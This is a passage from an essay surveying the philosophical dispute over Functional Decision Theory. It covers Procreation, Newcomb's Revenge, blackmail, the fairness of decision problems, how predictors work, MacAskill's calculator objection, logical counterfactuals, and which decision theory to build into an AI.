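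Procreation\*, Heighn's repaired version, is better. The father followed the same procedure as the agent, so FDT agents have FDT fathers and CDT agents have CDT fathers. The table shows all four combinations with Heighn's values, assuming fathers do what their theory recommends 99% of the time. The figures are expected values before the father chooses, so they include the chance that the daughter never exists.

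| | Daughter follows FDT | Daughter follows CDT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Father follows FDT | $99,000 | $990,000 |
| Father follows CDT | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Schwarz compares an FDT daughter and a CDT daughter who both have an FDT father, and the CDT daughter does better. In Procreation\*, each daughter's father followed the same theory she does, so the FDT daughter gets $99,000 and the CDT daughter gets $10,000. But for any given father, a daughter never does worse by following CDT. This is Newcomb's Problem with the father in the predictor's place, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who takes both boxes.

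A commenter under Heighn's post objected that the person choosing already exists. Heighn replied that if she exists and decides as her father did, she has children, so she isn't a CDT agent. Heighn added that if we take her existence as given, there isn't much left to decide. That is true only if father and daughter always choose alike. If they match 99% of the time, she still has a choice, and once she exists she gets $1,000,000 by staying childless and $100,000 by having children. omnizoid makes the same objection to both Procreation and the leg-cutting case in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*.

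In 2019 a commenter on Schwarz's blog asked why the father had children if they made him miserable. He must have reasoned about his own father, and so on back to a first ancestor whose father never faced the choice. That ancestor had no reason to have children, so the family should never have started. Schwarz later answered a similar objection by pointing out that his agent only has "reason to believe" that her father faced the same choice. If the first ancestor falsely believed this about his own father, FDT would have recommended having children. The same answer works for Procreation\*. But cases that rely on a false belief fall outside Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals, because they make that claim only for problems where the agent's beliefs are accurate.

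In the 2023 debate, omnizoid answered the charge of unfairness by arguing that FDT agents could do better in Procreation by following CDT. Heighn replied that following CDT wasn't one of the options, since the agent chooses only whether to have children. omnizoid answered that people who take CDT's advice still end up happy while Heighn's agents are miserable. Heighn is right about the options, but staying childless is one of them. They disagree about whether an FDT agent who chose to stay childless would have been born.

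### What counts as doing better

Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents get the most utility. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill distinguishes several claims in the passages where they say this. Some are about the utility an agent gets over her lifetime, others are about her average utility if she faced one dilemma repeatedly, and one is about her utility in other possible worlds. He thinks the lifetime reading is the most common. On that reading, FDT would be the wrong theory to follow in a world where people burned its followers at the stake. He also thinks it begs the question to claim that FDT gets the most expected utility in Newcomb's Problem, because CDT's defenders calculate expected utility differently.

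Schwarz prefers to judge a theory by how well it does across a wide range of decision problems "no matter how these problems came about", rather than by average success among selfish agents. By that test, CDT does better than FDT in Blackmail, because the comparison starts with someone who already faces the demand.

Caspar Oesterheld, whom a commenter quoted to Heighn, thinks there is no neutral way to settle this. He says there is no agreed measure for comparing decision theories even on a single problem, and he suspects that agreeing on one would be about as hard as agreeing on a theory. Heighn disagreed, saying that the utilities themselves are a clear measure in the Twin case. Heighn also suggested having 1,000 people play a problem on which EDT and FDT differ and seeing which theory's followers earn more. But the experiment would only show what each kind of player earns on average, and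 two-boxers already concede that one-boxers earn more in Newcomb's Problem.

The philosopher Brian Weatherson (2024) adds in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?* that for almost any pair of theories, there are cases where each does better on average than the other. He is writing about EDT's higher returns in Newcomb's Problem, but the point applies equally to FDT's. Jesse Clifton, in a co-written post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise finds that "winning" gives very little guidance for choosing between theories.

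### Newcomb's Revenge

Heighn responds by counting only fair problems, which excludes Schwarz's imagined case of someone who gives FDT agents worse options than CDT agents. Schwarz objects that Newcomb's Problem already punishes CDT agents. Heighn answers that it punishes two-boxers, because CDT agents have the same options as everyone else and choose to two-box.

Later in 2022, Schwarz described a case that is harder to dismiss in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. He accepts that someone who knows a Newcomb prediction is coming should bind herself to one-box, if she can. But he denies that we should all do so just in case, because we might instead meet Newcomb's Revenge. The transparent box again holds $1,000, but the demon has predicted what the agent would do in the original Newcomb's Problem and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she would two-box there. Everyone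 takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, including FDT agents. Agents who would one-box in the original problem therefore leave with $1,000, while those who would two-box leave with $1,001,000.

Heighn's distinction between punishing a choice and punishing a theory doesn't exclude this case, because the demon ignores which theory an agent holds. An EDT agent also gets $1,000, since she too one-boxes in the original problem.

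Yudkowsky and Soares's own definition does better, because it requires the outcome to depend on the agent's behavior "in the dilemma at hand". Schwarz objects that it doesn't specify the kind of dependence. A CDT agent could say that Newcomb's Problem is unfair, because the outcome depends partly on what is in the opaque box, which she can't control. A definition could avoid the word "depend" by calling a problem fair when any two agents who would behave alike in it can expect the same results. Newcomb's Problem is fair by this test, but Newcomb's Revenge is not, because everyone behaves alike in it and some leave a million dollars richer. The test doesn't mention FDT or subjunctive dependence, so Heighn can use it to exclude Newcomb's Revenge without assuming FDT.

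But Procreation also passes this neutral test of fairness. Every daughter in it has an FDT father. Daughters who have children get $100,000 and those who don't get $1,000,000, whatever theory they follow, and FDT agents have children. To call Procreation unfair, Heighn has to ask what would have happened to an FDT agent if FDT had recommended staying childless. Schwarz rejects this way of evaluating choices, which is FDT's own. So FDT doesn't win every problem that passes the neutral test.

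Excluding Newcomb's Revenge also doesn't make it less likely to happen. Schwarz considers it no more far-fetched than Newcomb's Problem. A commenter replied in 2023 that people constantly decide whether to trust one another by judging character, which resembles Newcomb's Problem, whereas demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. This reply is a better defense of FDT than the appeal to fairness, though it depends on facts about our world. Schwarz answered that the argument may assume people care only about things like money or prison years.

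### Changing what the agent cares about

Schwarz thinks a CDT agent with different preferences can get most of the benefits of FDT. If Twinky cares as much about her clone's sentence as about her own, she wants to minimize the total. If the clone stays silent, the total is 2 years if Twinky also stays silent and 10 if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is 10 years either way. Schwarz calls silence the dominant option, but with exactly equal concern, silence is never worse than confessing and not always better, so a Twinky who is certain that her clone will confess has no reason to stay silent.

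Concern for others won't help Donald resist blackmail, so Schwarz proposes giving him a sense of pride. If Donald would rather bring Stormy down with him than submit, he will refuse, and blackmailers will learn to avoid people like him. Schwarz suggests that evolution may have favored such feelings for this reason.

Heighn regards this as changing the question. He compares it to fixing a chess program that plays badly by declaring the opening position a win instead of improving its play. He also complains that each case needs its own adjustment, with altruism for Twinky and vengefulness for Donald. Schwarz replied that changing the problem is the point, since in many realistic situations agents with such preferences do better for themselves than pure egoists. Schwarz thinks CDT already solves the original cases correctly, and he brings in the new preferences to explain how agents can prosper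 without FDT. The chess analogy would be decisive if he were instead offering them as a solution to those cases.

If a blackmailer misjudges a proud CDT agent, the agent refuses and is ruined, just as an FDT agent would be. But the proud agent wanted to refuse, while a selfish FDT agent would have preferred, at that moment, to pay.

### Which theory to build into an AI

Schwarz says he would build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others if he wanted an agent to succeed in a world like ours. It would still two-box, but he thinks Newcomb's Problem practically never arises in our world. Heighn asks whether anyone would trust an artificial superintelligence that uses a theory that fails such a basic problem, and suspects the theory would fail elsewhere too. James compared thought experiments to software unit tests. On this view it doesn't matter how contrived they are, because a theory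 that passes them all will also do better in ordinary situations. Schwarz replied that someone still has to decide what counts as passing. MacAskill expects the best procedure for an AI to be messier than any of the three theories and to depend on its world and its computing resources.

Another commenter on Schwarz's blog gave him a more practical example in November 2022. Three identical autopilots send steering commands to a plane, which follows the majority. The other two will almost certainly agree, so each autopilot's command almost certainly changes nothing, and CDT gives it no reason to prefer the right command to a wrong one. Its command matters only if the others have failed, and then it should divert to the nearest airport. Schwarz doubted some details, but he was troubled by his own version, in which three human pilots vote on whether to continue. CDT seemed to tell each pilot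 to vote for diverting, though intuitively they should continue. He called this a Newcomb-type problem that is relatively easy to set up, which weakens his earlier claim that such problems hardly ever arise.

He added that he wasn't sure arbitrary AI systems should follow CDT. When a system's interactions with others are known in advance, it may be better to treat them all as parts of one larger agent and optimize that. The commenter thought FDT would fly the plane even worse. To evaluate a new steering command, an FDT autopilot might have to suppose that it had also given different commands in the past, which would contradict its instrument readings. Schwarz shared the worry but wanted a simpler case to confirm it.

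## When a prediction depends on your decision

Heighn's defense assumes that the predictor's model computes the same function as the agent. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that most predictors don't work this way. He adds that FDT's advice changes abruptly between the two kinds of predictor, and that no fact determines where one kind ends and the other begins.

### Scots and English

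A predictor can do well without modeling anyone's reasoning. She might know that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and fill box B for Scots. Or she might paint the transparent box the agent's favorite color, knowing that the agent will struggle to leave it behind. MacAskill thinks the vast majority of possible predictors are like this. FDT would treat their success as mere correlation, so it would recommend two-boxing in most versions of the problem that motivated it. He adds that the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

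Heighn accepts that FDT two-boxes when the prediction is based on the agent's nationality. In the 2021 defense, Heighn argues that this is correct because her decision procedure doesn't influence the prediction, and that the original motivation for FDT doesn't matter if the theory gets both versions right. Demski had suggested to MacAskill that Yudkowsky and Soares could accept two-boxing in such cases.

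Suppose equal numbers of Scots and English play, 90% of the Scots one-box, and 90% of the English two-box.

| | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A Scottish player gets | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| An English player gets | $0 | $1,000 |
| Average for everyone who makes this choice | $900,000 | $101,000 |

One-boxers average about nine times as much as two-boxers, but only because most of them are Scottish. Each of them would have gained an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes. Even an EDT agent two-boxes if she knows her nationality and the predictor's method. Heighn's answer is also consistent with FDT's advice to smoke in the Smoking Lesion, where the lesion plays the same role as nationality.

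But this answer means Heighn can no longer defend one-boxing just by pointing out that one-boxers end up richer. They end up richer in this case too, yet FDT tells the agent to two-box. Heighn must also claim that the prediction depends on the agent's decision, and defenders of CDT don't accept that dependence as a reason for choosing.

MacAskill's "most" also depends on what the agent knows, since the usual statement of Newcomb's Problem doesn't explain the predictor's method. Suppose an FDT agent assigns probability *m* to the predictor having a 99% accurate model of her, and otherwise expects something like the nationality rule. One-boxing raises the chance that B is full by 98 percentage points if there is a model and doesn't change it otherwise, so its expected advantage is *m* × $980,000 − $1,000. She should one-box if *m* is above about 0.1%, and two-box only if she is almost sure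 that nobody has modeled her.

### A predictor who keeps records

MacAskill also lists a predictor who knows the agent's past actions. In January 2022, Heighn argued in *Critiquing Scasper's Definition of Subjunctive Dependence* that FDT can one-box against such a predictor. Stephen Casper, who posts on LessWrong as scasper, had defined subjunctive dependence in terms of predictors, and Heighn thought Yudkowsky and Soares's original definition already covered every case that mattered.

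In Heighn's example, Omega has watched the agent play 100 earlier games and predicts one-boxing if and only if she one-boxed in more than half of them. Omega has no model of her, but her earlier choices came from the same procedure as her present one. If the procedure outputs "one box", it did so in the earlier games too, and box B is full. If it outputs "two boxes", box B is empty and she gets $1,000.

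Heighn learned from Soares that an FDT agent can earn even more by one-boxing in just over half of the games. Omega then keeps filling box B, and she averages almost $1,000,500. But because she one-boxes in some games and two-boxes in others, her choice in one no longer determines her choice in the rest. Casper replied that an agent who can change her strategy shouldn't think of Omega's prediction as depending on her present choice. Heighn agreed that in that case the prediction would depend on it only partly or not at all.

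If Omega bases its predictions on past choices, an agent who has one-boxed 100 times and knows that the next game is the last can take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. A farsighted CDT agent would also one-box in the early games, because those choices cause Omega's later predictions. This kind of predictor therefore gives the agent a distinctively FDT reason to one-box only if her decision procedure treats the games alike.

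### Sudden changes in advice

MacAskill's next objection concerns a physical process S, similar to the lesion, which makes people tend to one-box and determines whether the opaque box contains money. FDT recommends two-boxing here. In a second version, another agent looks at S and puts money in the box for people whom S will make one-box. MacAskill expects FDT's supporters to switch to one-boxing, since someone is now making a prediction, and he finds this arbitrary. He also imagines a series of cases in which S gradually becomes more like a predictor, so that at some point a tiny physical change would reverse FDT's advice.

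Heighn replied in 2021 that adding an agent to the example makes no difference. Someone who merely looks at S doesn't compute the chooser's decision function, so FDT recommends two-boxing with or without such an observer.

A commenter under omnizoid's second reply in the 2023 debate made the same point with a causal diagram. S influences both the agent's decision theory and the prediction, but no path leads from her decision theory to the prediction. Someone replied that the predictor examines the agent's brain, including the output of her reasoning. The commenter objected that this changes the example, because MacAskill's predictor looks only at S. If S did depend on her reasoning, FDT would recommend one-boxing whether or not another agent stood between S and the box.

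That settles the case of the onlooker, but not the whole series of cases. The series can end with a predictor who models the agent's reasoning, so subjunctive dependence must begin at some point in it. Heighn argues that there is no jump because the example contains no subjunctive dependence, but that is true only of the early cases.

In 2022 Heighn added that tiny physical changes can reverse good advice anyway. In Newcomb's Problem, a slight drop in the predictor's accuracy can make two-boxing the better choice. With accuracy *p*, the advantage of one-boxing is (2*p* − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000. This is zero at 50.05%, $200 at 50.06% and −$200 at 50.04%. The advice reverses where the options are equally good, so an agent who slightly misjudges the accuracy loses very little.

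Losing subjunctive dependence has a much larger effect. With a 99% accurate predictor, FDT values one-boxing at $979,000 more than two-boxing if the prediction depends on the agent's decision, and at $1,000 less if it doesn't. If computing the same function is all-or-nothing, a tiny change in S shifts this difference by $980,000, and Heighn's analogy doesn't explain a jump that large.

A better reply would be that dependence comes in degrees. Yudkowsky and Soares already allow that a predictor's errors weaken it. If dependence weakened gradually as the predictor's model became cruder, the advantage of one-boxing would shrink gradually too, and FDT's advice would again reverse at the point where the two options had equal expected utility. But FDT would then need a way to measure how much one computation depends on another.

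Bentham's Bulldog offered a related case in 2026. A gene correlates 99.9% with two-boxing. One predictor checks for the gene and puts $3,000 in the first box only if the agent lacks it, while the second box always contains $1,000. Another predictor simulates the agent with 99.9% accuracy and errs in exactly the cases where the gene is misleading. The two methods always give the same prediction, yet FDT supposedly recommends two-boxing against the gene test and one-boxing against the simulation. Bentham's Bulldog finds this absurd because, if both methods sent a signal and the first to arrive controlled the money, it surely wouldn't matter which was faster.

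Commenters answered that FDT recommends two-boxing in both versions. The simulation errs whenever the gene is misleading, so it predicts that a carrier will two-box even if she one-boxes, and her decision can't affect the prediction. This answer is right if the two predictions would match whatever she decided. If they only happen to match, the prediction from a faithful simulation would depend on her decision, while the prediction from the gene would not. FDT would then give different advice in the two versions, but the two methods could also have made different predictions about her, so it is less obvious that the choice of method can't matter.

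### The calculators

MacAskill's third objection is that no fact determines whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. If the sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator computes the sum and then negates it. If the sign means "positive" in that country, both calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. A predictor's simulation can also be interpreted in different ways, so FDT would recommend one-boxing under one interpretation and two-boxing under another.

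Heighn first answered, in 2021, that the calculators run different algorithms that both depend on one function, the one that gives the correct sum. In 2022 Heighn pointed out that FDT is about functions rather than algorithms. Quicksort and counting sort, for example, sort a list by different methods but compute the same function. Heighn's new answer was that the calculators compute different functions, since one turns "2 + 2" into "4" and the other turns it into "-4", but that the foreign one uses the ordinary one's function as a part, or "subfunction". In both answers, Heighn insisted that a calculator's properties can't depend on how people read its display.

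The 2022 answer is more precise, and it avoids interpretation if a function is just a pairing of typed symbols with displayed symbols. But on that definition, a calculator that displays Roman numerals also computes a different function from an ordinary calculator. Any dependence between them has to come from a shared subfunction, which is a looser requirement than computing the same function. Many unrelated programs share some step, such as adding two numbers. Heighn doesn't say how much two systems must share, or which part.

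A commenter asked why the relation couldn't run the other way, since the ordinary calculator could just as well find −4 first and then drop the sign. Another commenter replied that direction doesn't matter, because subjunctive dependence only means that the two outputs vary together across possible worlds. That definition fits the calculators, but it brings subjunctive dependence close to the mere correlation that FDT is supposed to ignore. Heighn answered that if 2 + 2 became 5 tomorrow, the calculators would show 5 and −5. The first commenter then asked what it could mean for one mathematical function to cause another, if a function is just a set of paired inputs and outputs. The question applies beyond calculators, because Yudkowsky and Soares propose a graph showing how a change in one logical fact affects others, but don't explain how to draw it.

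Differences in notation alone may be manageable. A commenter on the 2026 essay imagined twins playing a prisoner's dilemma in a red room and a blue room, whose programs use opposite conventions for capital letters. The first twin supposes that she cooperates. If she swaps "red" and "blue" throughout the record of her reasoning, it remains valid by the same rules. She can also prove that changing the capitals never affects what a program does. It follows that her twin cooperates too. This answers the calculator objection for exact translations, where one system's output can be worked out from the other's.

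MacAskill expects any account of physical computation to count too many physical processes as running the same algorithm. Most accounts pair physical states with computational ones, and the same physical process usually allows many pairings. If some part of the US economy happened to match FDT's algorithm, then supposing a different output would mean supposing a different economy as well as a different prediction.

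A commenter on the Substack version of Bentham's Bulldog's essay suggested using the philosopher David Chalmers's account of computation. On that account, a physical system implements a computation only if its parts correspond to the parts of the computation and would interact correctly in every state, including states that never occur. The commenter thought the two calculators would then count as one algorithm with different labels. Bentham's Bulldog replied that the economy might still match. The commenter answered that the economy would have to contain something like a complete simulation of a human brain, and accepted that a decision could affect the economy if it did.

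Chalmers's standard makes accidental matches very unlikely, but it also excludes most predictors. A predictor that uses a simplified model of the agent doesn't reproduce the structure of her brain, so it fails the standard, as the economy does. The standard also counts quicksort and counting sort as different computations, though FDT is supposed to treat them alike.

### Supposing that a function had a different output

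These disputes all depend on what would change if the agent's decision function had a different output, which Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge is logically impossible. MacAskill similarly tries to imagine that 6288 + 1048 does not equal 7336. Either mathematics would then be radically different or, because everything follows from a contradiction, every statement would be true. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so he ends up imagining a worthless world without atoms or electrons, which doesn't help him choose a box.

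Schwarz compares FDT's supposition with proofs by contradiction. To prove that there is no largest prime, mathematicians suppose that there is one and accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. If FDT recommends one-boxing, the same method implies that, had it recommended two-boxing, box B would be empty, contain a million dollars and contain a round square.

The agent could avoid this by refusing to draw some conclusions. But she presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, some of which imply that her supposition is false. Being certain of the axioms but not of what they imply breaks the rules of probability. Schwarz therefore doubts Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that they can adapt a theorem by the decision theorist James Joyce, which derives CDT's way of ranking options from more basic rules about preference.

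When the agent supposes that FDT gave a different answer to one problem, it is also unclear whether she should keep its answers to other problems fixed. If those answers change too, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

In the January 2022 reaction, Heighn set these complaints aside as irrelevant to the post's purpose. Schwarz replied in the comments that they show that FDT is an underdeveloped sketch, whereas CDT and EDT are actual theories. Leaving the complaints out does little harm in a case like Bomb\*, where both sides agree on what FDT recommends. It matters more for MacAskill's objections, because the answers to them depend on which predictions would change along with the decision.

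Schwarz wonders why the agent doesn't instead suppose something possible, such as that she is the kind of agent who chooses a given option. Heighn often argues in much this way, by comparing one-boxers with two-boxers. In a passage quoted in *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it isn't enough for her to imagine running a different function, because she must also imagine that everyone who predicts her actual function predicts something different.

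That is a good reason when the other system has had no contact with her, like the aliens who discover arithmetic independently. But a predictor who studied her beforehand would have found a different kind of agent, and this would have caused a different prediction. Schwarz's supposition could therefore support one-boxing in Newcomb's Problem and paying in Parfit's Hitchhiker without supposing anything mathematically impossible. The result would be closer to Justin Fisher's "Disposition-Based Decision Theory", which Schwarz says FDT already resembles.

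Demski defends FDT by saying it was partly vague by design, as an umbrella for several related theories. He points to a more definite one of these, updateless decision theory (UDT), which evaluates policies using the agent's earlier probabilities, as he does in Bomb. In single-player games, UDT doesn't require supposing that false mathematical statements are true, and Demski thinks that covers much of MacAskill's critique. UDT doesn't settle games with several players or uncertainty about logic. Demski adds that EDT also has trouble when an agent is a computer program that can prove too much about its own actions. This makes the problem less specific to FDT but doesn't solve it.

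### Similar but not identical reasoners

Most real predictors would use an algorithm similar to the agent's rather than an exact copy. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is no fact of the matter about whether the predictor's algorithm would have given a different output if the agent's had. If that is right, FDT gives no advice even in Newcomb's Problem, unless the predictor runs an exact simulation.

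If FDT is repaired by asking what the agent would expect if she learned her algorithm's output, it implies that she shouldn't smoke in the Smoking Lesion, for the same reason as EDT. Counting only the effects on other algorithms avoids this result in the original case, but not in a variant from Bentham's Bulldog. In the variant, an algorithm checks for the lesion and, if it finds one, damages the person's health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her decision is then evidence about that algorithm's output, so the theory again implies that she shouldn't smoke.

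One commenter replied by asking for a single decision problem that FDT's defenders had been unable to answer. The commenter thought that hard cases, such as how strongly one person's decision to vote correlates with other people's, call for better estimates rather than a better theory. But suppose two voters make the same choice 80% of the time, partly because they reason alike and partly because they read the same newspaper. EDT can use the 80% figure, while FDT requires the share of it that comes from their shared reasoning, which better data can't supply until someone defines it.

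Work on such definitions is unfinished. Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, sketched an informal scheme and hoped that someone would formalize it. In 2026 a commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's essay recommended notes by Martín Soto and Demski toward a version of updateless decision theory for agents with limited computing power, but thought the notes still lacked a precise construction.

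Another commenter pointed to primality testing, where reasoning from a false mathematical premise already works. A number that passes enough randomized tests is very probably prime, because a number that wasn't prime would probably have failed them. If the number is in fact prime, that reasoning depends on what the tests would have shown if a mathematical truth had been false. Mathematicians can calculate the chance of failure because they know how numbers that aren't prime behave in these tests. FDT has no comparable rule for working out what a similar but different reasoner would have done.
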